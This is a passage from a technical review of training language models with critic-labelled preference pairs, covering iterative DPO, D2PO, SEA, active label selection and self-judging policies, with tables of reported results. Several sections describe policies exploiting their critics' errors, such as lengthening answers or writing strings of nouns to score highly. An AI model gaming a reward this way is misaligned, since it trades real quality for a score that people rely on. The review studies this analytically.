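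Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs on the Reddit task, with the large language model PaLM 2-L as judge. Random pairs from 8 samples gave a win rate of 68.5% against the example summaries, and random pairs from 64 samples gave little more, 68.8%. Having the critic select among the 64 through a tournament, which favours high-scoring responses, raised the rate to 71.1%. Rejection sampling followed by random pairing reached 71.9%, and adding a tournament brought no further gain.

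Another option is to require a minimum score gap and drop pairs below it. In the four-response example, the critic scores the middle two responses 0.7 and 0.4, which implies only a 57% chance that the label is right. A threshold removes pairs like this, but it also removes prompts on which the policy's responses are all about equally good. The threshold matters less when the best and worst responses are already far apart, and Dong and colleagues drop a pair only if its two responses are identical.

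A reward model scores 16 responses in 16 passes, whereas a model that compares two responses at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Dong and colleagues chose a reward model partly for this reason, although their pairwise model was more accurate on reasoning.

### Prompts and the reference model

Adding new prompts takes little work in this procedure because no person has to label the responses. Dong and colleagues used new prompts in every round but kept the earlier pairs, so in the third round they trained on the pairs from all three. Lin and colleagues closely followed this recipe in their experiment on iterative DPO, but in each round they trained only on that round's pairs.

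Each round can start from the latest policy and still use the original one as the reference model, as Dong and colleagues did. The choice of reference determines how far the policy may move. With a fixed critic and a fixed reference, the best policy is the same in every round. If each round instead took the previous round's policy as its reference, and each reached its optimum, the factors exp(r/β) would multiply. After T rounds, the best policy would be

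π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( T r(x, y) / β )

Three rounds at β = 0.1 would then amount to one round at β = 0.033, which gives the critic's scores three times as much weight.

### What is a noisy label worth?

A simple calculation shows how much a silver label is worth if the critic's errors are independent. Code a label as +1 if the first response wins and −1 if the second wins. If people prefer the first response with probability p, the average of many clean labels is 2p − 1. A critic that flips each label with probability 1 − a shrinks this average to

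(2a − 1)(2p − 1)

Labels of accuracy a carry 2a − 1 times the signal of clean labels. When preferences are close to even, each label still has a variance of about 1, so the noise stays the same. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so n labels of accuracy a are worth about n(2a − 1)² clean ones.

| Accuracy of the labels | Clean labels that 16,000 of them are worth |
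|---|---|
| 60% | 640 |
| 71.3% (Zhao's reward model) | 2,900 |
| 73.2% (Zhao's ranking model) | 3,500 |
| 75% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10,200 |

Zhao and colleagues' ranking model was less than 2 points more accurate than their reward model, but by this formula each of its labels is worth 18% more.

The formula overstates the value of noisy labels when preferences are lopsided. If people choose one response 90% of the time, 16,000 labels at 75% accuracy are worth only about 1,700 clean ones for estimating that share. But measured accuracy can understate how good a critic is, because the human labels it is tested against are noisy too. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better and a single person picks it 80% of the time. If a critic agrees with that person 73% of the time and their errors are independent, the critic picks the better response 88% of the time. Its labels would be more reliable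 than the individual human labels it learned from, because training averages over many people's choices.

### Why the errors don't cancel

If errors were independent, developers could make up for any inaccuracy by generating more labels. But a static critic is a fixed function. If it overrates long answers on one prompt, it will probably overrate them on the next. Even slight dependence sets a limit. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of ρ, the average of n labels is only as precise as that of

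n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 16,000 labels are worth 99 independent ones, and no number of labels is worth more than 100. Real errors don't all share one correlation, but any mistake common to the whole set survives averaging in the same way.

Dong and colleagues saw this with length. They ran their procedure with two critics, and once more with a penalty of one reward point per 1,000 characters.

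| Critic | Correlation of score with length | Average response length | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 0.19 | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Their reward model | 0.06 | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Their reward model with length penalty | – | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |

The critic with the stronger length bias produced the longest answers and the lowest score on AlpacaEval 2. Even a correlation of 0.06 had a large effect, since the penalty cut the average length by 42%. Whether shorter answers are better depends on the benchmark. The score fell by 7 points on Arena-Hard, which uses difficult chat prompts and does not correct for length.

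The policy also reached a lower training loss on UltraRM's labels. Dong and colleagues suggest that these labels were more consistent and easier to learn. A low loss on silver labels is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct, because a simple bias is also easy to learn.

Sampling more responses makes this problem worse, because the critic is more likely to overrate at least one of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that on MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

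### How silver labels can help without new information

By the data-processing argument, a static critic can't add to the information it learned from, but its labels can make that information easier for the policy to use. Suppose the policy often restates the question before answering, and the gold pairs come from other models that rarely do this. DPO on the gold pairs does little to change the habit, because few of those pairs contain it. A reward model trained on the same pairs may have learned that people dislike padding. If it can apply this to the policy's own responses, each silver-labelled pair contrasts one of the policy's own mistakes with a better alternative.

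The policy may move so far from the responses in the gold data that few gold labels would cover its own responses. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF run by Anthropic in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) times the probability that the starting policy did.

Liu and colleagues tested how much silver labels help by training a 770-million-parameter policy with the DPO loss in three ways. One used the human-labelled pairs directly. The other two used critic-labelled samples from the initial policy, one with rejection sampling and one without. The table gives each policy's win rate according to PaLM 2-L, how often human raters chose its response as the best of the three, and the raters' average quality score out of 5. The dialogue prompts come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

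| Training pairs | Summaries: win rate / chosen as best / quality | Dialogue: win rate / chosen as best / quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 67.7% / 21% / 3.84 | 24.0% / 15% / 3.04 |
| Critic-labelled samples | 69.0% / 10% / 3.74 | 39.6% / 22% / 3.21 |
| Critic-labelled samples after rejection sampling | 71.9% / 48% / 4.02 | 41.0% / 31% / 3.37 |

Silver labels with rejection sampling did best on every measure. Without rejection sampling, they still helped on dialogue, but human raters liked the resulting summaries less than those from direct training. The automatic judge scored them slightly higher. The two critic-trained policies may have produced similar summaries and split the votes, which could explain the low 10% share. But vote splitting wouldn't explain the lower quality score, and a second version of the experiment with a different loss had the same result.

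The critic in this experiment had 11 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the policy, so its labels could also pass on knowledge from the larger model's pre-training. When Liu and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter policy too, the advantage of rejection sampling over direct training shrank from 4 points to 1 on summaries but stayed at about 17 points on dialogue. The critic's larger size therefore can't fully explain the advantage.

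Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Direct training on human pairs gave an 82.9% win rate against the example summaries, and training on samples labelled by the ranking model gave 86.2%. But the ranking model was also the judge, which favours the policy trained on its labels. Training on samples labelled by the reward model gave 82.4%, no better than direct training. Stability was a clearer advantage, because direct training kept making the summaries longer, while training on the policy's own samples converged.

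### Asking a language model to judge each pair

A general-purpose language model can replace the trained critic. In Online AI Feedback (OAIF), which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt and a separate language model picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains that the policy then trains on that pair immediately, and that the method works with the DPO, squared, or hinge loss.

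Using a general model as the judge requires no gold labels, and developers can change the standard by rewriting the judge's instructions. But the judge's preferences come from its own training, which may have included a lot of feedback from other people. A policy trained this way may improve because it indirectly draws on that additional human judgement, so its success is weak evidence of how much a policy can improve with a fixed number of gold labels. If the gold labels record the preferences of a particular group, a general judge's preferences may differ from them.

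A modern judge isn't necessarily much more accurate than a small trained critic. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested models on 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4o agreed with the users 67.7% of the time, while two trained reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, agreed 66.6% and 64.6% of the time. All three models are from 2024. Training matters more for small judges. When Dong and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the difficult chat pairs in the original *RewardBench*, it got 44.3% right, while the reward model trained from it got 65.1%.

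The choice of judge also affects the policy. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) applied online DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. A 34-billion-parameter judge improved results more consistently across benchmarks than a 7-billion-parameter judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes OAIF for using only the judge's choice of the better response, and instead has the judge score each response numerically. Scores can show how much better one response is than another, but the judge must apply the same scale to every response.

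### Does a more accurate critic give a better policy?

Lin and colleagues compared their two kinds of classifier, a reward model and the implicit reward of the DPO policy, as critics in separate runs of iterative DPO. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and then ran two rounds on new prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and the critic chose the best and worst. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

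| Critic | Before preference training | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labeling with the reward model improved the DPO policy by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for labeling with the implicit reward. Most of the gain came in the first round. The larger improvement from the reward model is consistent with its higher accuracy in ranking unseen pairs.

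Accuracy may not be the only cause, because the implicit reward comes from the same policy that then trains on its labels. When training starts, the policy already ranks the new pairs in the labelled order, and DPO gives such pairs less weight. The experiment also covers one small model, and chance could shift each win rate by around a point because AlpacaEval has only about 800 prompts.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had nine reward models label the same 128,000 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. The preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected one came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for every critic. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the policies after one round of DPO, in 12,190 blind votes.

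| Critic | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *No preference training with a critic* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine critics, including the largest, brought no improvement, although all nine had done well on the original *RewardBench*.

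A critic's accuracy did predict its policy's score when the test data resembled the goal. Accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor tried, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Accuracy on a critic's worst category of prompts predicted the score better than its average accuracy did, which would make sense if a policy learns to exploit whatever its critic judges badly. But there were only nine critics, so the true correlation could easily be 0.3 or 0.9.

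Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the most accurate critic doesn't always produce the best policy. They saved reward models at different stages of training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%, and used them to train T5 language models to answer factual questions. Critics of moderate accuracy produced the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. But the three other reward models used to judge those policies had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly higher than those of the best critics in the experiment, so their scores may not show which policy is really better. The experiment also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO on labelled pairs.

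In *RewardBench 2*, how well a critic's accuracy predicts results depends on how developers use the critic. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the response picked from 16 candidates. With PPO, the score separated poor critics from decent ones, but critics scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the critic and the policy were built from different models, or when the critic was trained on a different kind of prompt. If the same holds for labelling pairs, developers should choose new prompts that resemble the critic's training data.

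In their work on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues prove that the same critic can train one policy quickly and another slowly, because it may give clearly different scores to the likely responses of one but not the other. In some of their experiments, a learned reward model trained a better policy than the true reward did. Their theory covers methods that use the size of the reward. DPO on pairs uses only the order, so close scores needn't slow it down if the order is right. Accuracy on the policy's own samples therefore matters more for pair labelling than for reinforcement learning.

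### How developers have labelled their pairs

According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic's early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 were trained in repeated rounds with new human labels. Open projects usually couldn't afford this and used models to label their data instead. Zephyr, an early open chat model, was trained with offline DPO on labels from a proprietary model. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO was trained iteratively on labels from a trained critic with only 0.4 billion parameters and reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, so a useful critic can be far smaller than its policy.

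These accounts date from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, *RewardBench 2* listed labelling for online DPO as one of several uses of reward models, alongside reinforcement learning, filtering training data and choosing among finished responses. It advises developers to repeat the highest-scoring critic's training recipe on a model from the same family as their policy, rather than download that critic.

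## How many human labels does a critic save when it is updated during training?

The saving in real human labels is unknown, because the main experiments used formulas or other models in place of people. In those experiments, methods with an updated critic reached the same reward with roughly a tenth to a half of the gold labels. The larger savings came only partly from the critic, and also from labelling the policy's latest responses and choosing which pairs to label.

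The most direct test is D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO). Singhal and colleagues hypothesized that, when labels are scarce, learning to assess responses is easier for a model than learning to produce them. If so, a few gold labels on the policy's latest responses should be enough to correct the critic, which can then label many similar responses.

### One cycle of D2PO

D2PO adds regular corrections to the static procedure. On Word Collector, the task that rewards a response for each of 30 common words it contains, a cycle works like this:

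1. The policy writes two responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. The critic scores both, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on the resulting 32 silver-labelled pairs.
3. The procedure picks the 2 pairs whose scores are closest together.
4. The gold source, here the word count, labels those 2 pairs.
5. The critic trains on the 2 gold labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.
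6. The procedure discards all 32 pairs and starts again with the updated policy and critic.

Suppose the critic scores two responses 0.52 and 0.49, but they contain 8 and 11 of the words, so the critic has ranked the wrong one higher. The policy has already trained on that wrong label, and training on the gold label now pushes it the other way. More importantly, the correction changes how the critic will label the next 32 pairs.

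The critic trains only on gold labels, because silver labels are its own predictions and training on them would treat those predictions as evidence. The policy trains on both kinds, and silver labels greatly outnumber gold ones.

### Tasks and label budgets

Singhal and colleagues used three other artificial tasks besides Word Collector: Unique Nouns, Contrastive Distillation and Math Expressions. In Math Expressions, the policy simplifies an arithmetic expression step by step. Its reward is minus the number of edits needed to correct its working, so a perfect answer scores 0. The policy for this task had 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the policies for the other three.

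Every run started with 1,600 gold labels on responses that didn't come from the policy's later training. D2PO then collected the rest of its labels during training.

| Task | Gold labels before training | Gold labels during training | Silver labels | Silver labels per new gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 1,600 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Word Collector | 1,600 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 16 |
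| Contrastive Distillation | 1,600 | 2,000 | 64,000 | 32 |
| Math Expressions | 1,600 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16 |

The competing methods had the same total number of gold labels. Offline DPO and online DPO with a static critic received all of them before training. Gold-only online DPO collected labels on the policy's latest responses, as D2PO did, but had no critic, so comparing it with D2PO shows what the critic adds.

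### What 50,000 labels on old responses can do

Before testing the full method, Singhal and colleagues compared three ways of using a much larger set of 50,000 gold labels, all collected before training. The table gives the final gold reward, where higher is better.

| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
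| PPO with a static critic | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a static critic | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO with a static critic did best on all four tasks. It used the same loss and gold labels as offline DPO, so its improvement over offline DPO came from training on the policy's own samples with the critic's labels. PPO also had a critic but did worse than offline DPO on two tasks, so results also depend on how the policy learns from the critic.

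On Word Collector, though, even the best of these methods reached only 7.8 out of a possible 30. Gold-only online DPO, which has no critic, reached 16.2 with about a ninth as many labels. It used 5,600, of which 4,000 were on the policy's latest responses. On this task, at least, much of the gain that people might attribute to updating the critic comes from labeling the policy's latest responses.

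### How much the updated critic adds

With equal budgets, both methods that collected gold labels during training did much better than those that collected them all beforehand. D2PO reached a higher reward than gold-only online DPO on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. It reached the maximum reward sooner on Unique Nouns but had no clear advantage on Math Expressions. These results are averages over three runs, scored on 200 held-out prompts.

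Singhal and colleagues give one specific figure for the saving, and it contains an error. They write that D2PO reached a reward of about 35 on Word Collector with 100 labels, while gold-only training needed 300. But the maximum reward on that task is 30, and the gold-only baseline scored 16.2 after 4,000 new labels. The figure is probably for Unique Nouns, where the static critic trained on 50,000 labels reached 33.2 and sample responses score up to 40.

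The threefold saving on Unique Nouns, even if right, leaves out the 1,600 labels that each method used before training. With those included, D2PO needed 1,700 labels and the baseline 1,900, a saving of about 11%. Singhal and colleagues report that the starting set didn't affect how the methods compared, so the proportional saving might be larger with a smaller starting set. Unique Nouns is also the easiest of their tasks to optimize. When asked to create a time-tracking app, one policy earned a reward of 40 by writing a string of nouns that began "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team". A saving on this task shows how fast a method can steer a policy towards a simple target, but it is little help in estimating how many labels it would take to teach good judgement.

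The methods also differed in how many pairs the policy trained on. On Word Collector, D2PO's policy trained on 64,000 silver-labelled pairs, while the gold-only baseline had 4,000 new pairs and made four passes over each batch. Singhal and colleagues tested whether more passes would close the gap.

| Passes over each gold-labelled batch | Pairs processed | Reward on Word Collector |
|---|---|---|
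| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

More passes improved the policy up to a point and then ruined it. Mixing in older gold-labelled pairs didn't help either, with a best score of 14.5. So the unequal number of updates doesn't make the comparison unfair, because a small set of gold labels can't support 64,000 updates. These results suggest that the critic saves labels by supplying enough different examples to keep training without repeating the same few pairs. This takes more computing time, since the policy has to generate the extra responses.

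### The results on chat

Singhal and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies on UltraFeedback prompts. In one version, GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5 and supplied 500 new gold labels, which cost $60 per run. In each cycle, the critic labelled 1,280 pairs and GPT-4 labelled 100. D2PO reached a higher GPT-4 reward than the other methods within this budget.

That result is less certain than the ones on artificial tasks. The GPT-4 curves are moving averages over responses labelled during training, so they may partly depend on which pairs each method sent for labelling. A second version used a reward model called Eurus for the gold labels and tested on a fixed set of 200 prompts. D2PO again reached a higher reward than online DPO.

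The advantage did not carry over to length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Source of gold labels | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before online training | – | 7.34 |
| Online DPO with a static critic | – | 8.10 |
| Gold-only online DPO | GPT-4 | 6.37 |
| D2PO | GPT-4 | 8.26 |
| Gold-only online DPO | Eurus | 10.43 |
| D2PO | Eurus | 6.34 |

D2PO was about 2 points ahead with GPT-4's labels and 4 points behind with Eurus's. Singhal and colleagues found no consistent pattern and suggest that their gold rewards don't match what AlpacaEval measures. They also say that training didn't lower performance on the benchmark, although two of the five trained policies scored about a point below the starting model. Chance could explain a drop of that size but probably not the 4-point deficit with Eurus. Reaching a high gold reward with fewer labels is useful only to the extent that the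 reward measures quality, and D2PO may have earned its higher reward from Eurus by exploiting quirks that AlpacaEval's judge doesn't share.

### Does the critic stay accurate?

An updated critic can save labels only if it ranks the policy's latest responses more accurately than a static critic. Singhal and colleagues checked this by sampling pairs of responses from the policy throughout training and comparing the critic's rankings with those of the gold reward.

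A static critic trained on 50,000 labels generally became less accurate as the policy changed, especially on Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The updated critic in D2PO stayed above chance and sometimes improved, even though it had far fewer labels. It was also often more accurate than the policy's implicit reward, which suggests that the critic had information the policy hadn't yet learned to use.

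The static critic may also have declined partly because the policy's responses became more alike as it improved, which would make any two of them harder to rank. But harder pairs can't explain the whole difference, because Singhal and colleagues found that the updated critic did better than its own starting version on responses from the same D2PO runs. The updated critic had trained on more labels than its starting version, but a shortage of labels doesn't explain why the critic trained on 50,000 labels failed.

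The critic's accuracy determines how much each cycle gains from silver labels. The 32 silver labels in a Word Collector cycle are worth nothing at 50% accuracy, 1.3 gold labels at 60% and 5.1 at 70%, by the earlier formula for noisy labels, which assumes independent errors. If two well-placed gold labels raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would therefore add more through later silver labels than through their direct effect on the policy.

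With Eurus as the gold source, the updated critic was more accurate than the static one early in training, but by a smaller margin than on the artificial tasks. Of the accuracy tests, this one is the most realistic and gives the least reason to expect a large saving in human labels.

### Does it matter what kind of critic is used?

D2PO works with any critic that can rank two responses. Singhal and colleagues tried a reward model, a separate DPO model trained only on gold labels, and the policy itself, which ranks responses by its implicit reward.

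D2PO gave similar results whether its critic was a reward model or a separate DPO model. The simplest explanation of why D2PO saves labels is that reward models classify preferences better than policies do, but in that case the reward model should have been the better critic. In these experiments, keeping the critic separate from the policy and up to date seems to have mattered more than how the critic computes its score.

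Using the policy as its own critic was much less reliable. Training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, and the reward was low on Word Collector. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training the policy on its own noisy labels also made it worse at ranking responses. However, the policy was the best critic on Contrastive Distillation. That task may suit a policy unusually well because its gold reward is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, which is close to how an implicit reward works.

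### Does the critic help when the gold labels are the same?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, compared training with and without a critic on a fixed number of expert labels. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 example answers and had it write four responses to each new prompt. GPT served as the expert and scored 1,700 of these responses. They used these scores to train a second copy of Llama 2 as a critic that writes a short evaluation and a score from 0 to 5. The critic scored the remaining responses, and the best and worst for each prompt formed about 15,000 pairs for DPO.

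The resulting policy improved by a little over 1 percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Forming the pairs directly from the expert scores, without a critic, gave an improvement of less than 0.1 points. The critic therefore made the same expert scores more useful, but the gain was small in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues trained the critic once, on the starting policy's responses, so their experiment supports silver labelling from a few fresh labels but doesn't test repeated updates.

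*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests repeated critic updates with a method called SEA. The critic is an ensemble of several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model. SEA measures the critic's uncertainty by how much their scores differ, and uses it to choose pairs for gold labelling. It trains the policy on a mixture of gold labels and silver labels from the ensemble.

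On summaries of Reddit posts, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many gold labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rate. It outperformed online training that lacked active selection for policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with each of three preference losses. A reward model supplied the gold labels in the main experiments.

Liu and colleagues also added the parts of SEA one at a time, using the smallest policy. Choosing pairs with the critic improved on gold-only online DPO, and training on silver labels improved the policy further. This test comes closer to isolating the value of silver labels than most comparisons in this area. In a related variant, an updated critic picked the best of several responses from a fixed policy. That variant stopped improving once the critic had settled, because the critic could only choose among responses the policy could write.

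### A tenfold saving with a larger policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the largest measured saving, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma policies with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 varied prompts, and simulated the human choices with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000.

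For every batch of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses each, and the simulated human compares one pair per prompt. The critic learns from these 64 choices straight away. The policy then trains on the labelled pairs and on further pairs that the critic ranks, including pairs for 64 prompts with no gold labels at all. Unlike in D2PO, the gold labels never train the policy directly. For a response y compared with y′, the strength of the policy's update is

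P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the critic's estimate and ε is a small positive number. If P is 0.7 and ε is zero, the update raises the probability of y with strength 0.2 and lowers that of y′ with the same strength. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the strengths become 0.25 and 0.15. Asghari and colleagues call this addition an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the policy's performance collapsed after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

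The tenfold saving measures the combined effect of updating the critic and the policy after every batch, adding the nudge and choosing informative pairs. It doesn't isolate the value of having a critic, because the offline method used one too. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on fresh labels, without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method with a reward model. That supports the hypothesis behind D2PO at a much larger scale, though equal work on the direct approach might have narrowed the gap.

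They also project that a million labels would match a billion under offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. The projection fits the win rate w after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be slightly more than twice as large for the new method as for the old one. The offline curve must also keep its shape from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold saving is a result, whereas the thousandfold one depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

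### Which pairs should people label?

A human label teaches a critic little if the critic can already predict which of the two responses people would prefer. *Active learning* uses a limited number of labels on the examples expected to teach a model most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labelling near-ties, which are pairs of responses with similar rewards, and proves a bound on the number of labels needed that depends on the problem's difficulty.

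The Bradley-Terry model gives a reason to favour near-ties, because their labels are the most informative. If one response wins with probability p, a label carries p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the difference in the two responses' scores. That is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that one response wins 95% of the time, so about five labels on the lopsided pair carry as much information as one on the even pair.

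D2PO follows this rule when it picks the pairs with the closest scores. But Singhal and colleagues found that random selection generally worked about as well, and worked better on Contrastive Distillation. One likely reason is that two responses with close scores may be equally good, in which case asking a person to choose between them wastes a label.

Disagreement between scoring networks is a sign that the critic lacks information, but a small gap between one network's scores is not. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Any sensible critic would give "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." nearly equal scores, and a label comparing them would teach it nothing about sentiment. The paper's method instead picks "positive" and "Neutral.", because its 100 scoring networks disagree most about which of these is better.

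*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends almost the opposite of labelling near-ties. Two of its selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and the resulting datasets gave results comparable to or better than those from ordinary datasets, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Labels can serve two purposes, so the two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. A critic may learn more about where the boundary lies from a near-tie, while a policy may learn more from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one.

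The SEA experiments fit this reading. Liu and colleagues compared the quality of the final policies produced by three rules for choosing response pairs. The best rule paired a response that the critic rated highly with one that the ensemble was uncertain about. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone came second. Pairing two highly rated responses was the least efficient. They attribute this partly to the weaker training signal from responses of similar quality.

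Active selection can also lose its advantage as models grow. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method, active preference learning (APL), which picks pairs using the policy's implicit reward. APL saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter policy but almost none with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, having the expert score varied examples instead of random ones raised MMLU scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

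A critic can also be confident and wrong, so if people label only the pairs it is uncertain about, they may never see its most confident mistakes. *CoAct* (2026) divides its gold-label budget between uncertain and confident cases. It measures confidence by how consistent a response is with the model's other responses to the same prompt, and labels the remaining pairs by that consistency alone.

### Getting more from labels already collected

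Developers who update a critic must decide what to do with labels on older responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new critic, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and used it to train the policy with PPO.

Training each critic on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. Keeping old labels makes training the critic slower but requires no extra annotation, so there is little reason to discard them when the label budget is fixed. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Updating the critic reduced how much the policies exploited its errors, but they still exploited some after the fourth round.

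Training can also supplement a small set of human labels with responses that nobody has compared. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combines 611 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback with 20,786 single responses from a chat dataset. Its method, SSPO, scores each response by the policy's average log-probability per token. It finds the threshold that best separates preferred from rejected responses in the labelled pairs, then treats unpaired responses above it as good and those below it as bad. Early training relies on the labelled pairs, whose weight can later fall to about 3%.

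With Mistral 7B, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.2% for the best competing method trained on the same 611 pairs. It also beat every competing method trained on ten times as many pairs, where the best score was 19.1%. But with Llama 3 8B and 611 pairs, SSPO did about as well as the best competing method, at 14.8% against 14.9%.

The gain with Mistral may come from imitating the added chat responses, which are often detailed and well organized, rather than from better use of the preference labels. An artificial test by Lee and colleagues also suggests a source other than the labels. They trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, but with half of the labels reversed, so the labels gave no information about which word should win. SSPO still ranked 75.7% of test pairs correctly with 10 labelled pairs, but only 56.3% with 100.

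## Can the policy act as its own critic?

A policy can improve by training on its own rankings, but the gains usually end after a few rounds, and the policy gets worse if it judges its own responses too badly. This method saves developers from having to train, store or update a second model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a reward model frozen after training limits how good the policy can become, whereas a policy that judges itself may get better at judging as it gets better at answering.

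A policy can act as its own critic either by scoring its samples with its implicit reward or by grading them in words when developers prompt it to.

### Ranking samples by the implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their method DICE. It starts from a policy that has already been through DPO and repeats the cycle used with a static critic, pairing the best and worst of 16 responses to each prompt. It differs in three ways:

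1. The score is the policy's implicit reward minus a penalty α for every character of length. A search finds the value of α at which preferred and rejected responses are about equally long on average.
2. The policy trains on a mixture of the new pairs and pairs from the original dataset.
3. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference model, and its log-ratio to the previous policy becomes the new implicit reward.

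In the first round, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones without the penalty and 21 characters shorter with it. The original pairs help keep the policy from forgetting what it learned from the gold labels. GPT-4 labelled these pairs, which come from UltraFeedback, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human preference data.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after one and two rounds.

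| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 13.40 / 4.96 | 20.22 / 21.04 |
| Pairs graded by the prompted policy | 15.36 / 14.14 | 20.30 / 21.80 |
| DICE | 19.03 / 20.71 | 25.08 / 27.55 |

DICE gained 8.02 points with Zephyr and 9.35 with Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tuned β for every method on this benchmark, which may inflate all the figures. But scores also rose on Arena-Hard, from 10.2 to 18.5 with Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 with Llama 3. The judge there was a different model.

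Most of the first-round gain with Zephyr depended on the length penalty:

| Share of original pairs | No penalty | Chosen penalty | Double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 18.88 | 14.40 |
| Half | 15.92 | 19.03 | 14.91 |

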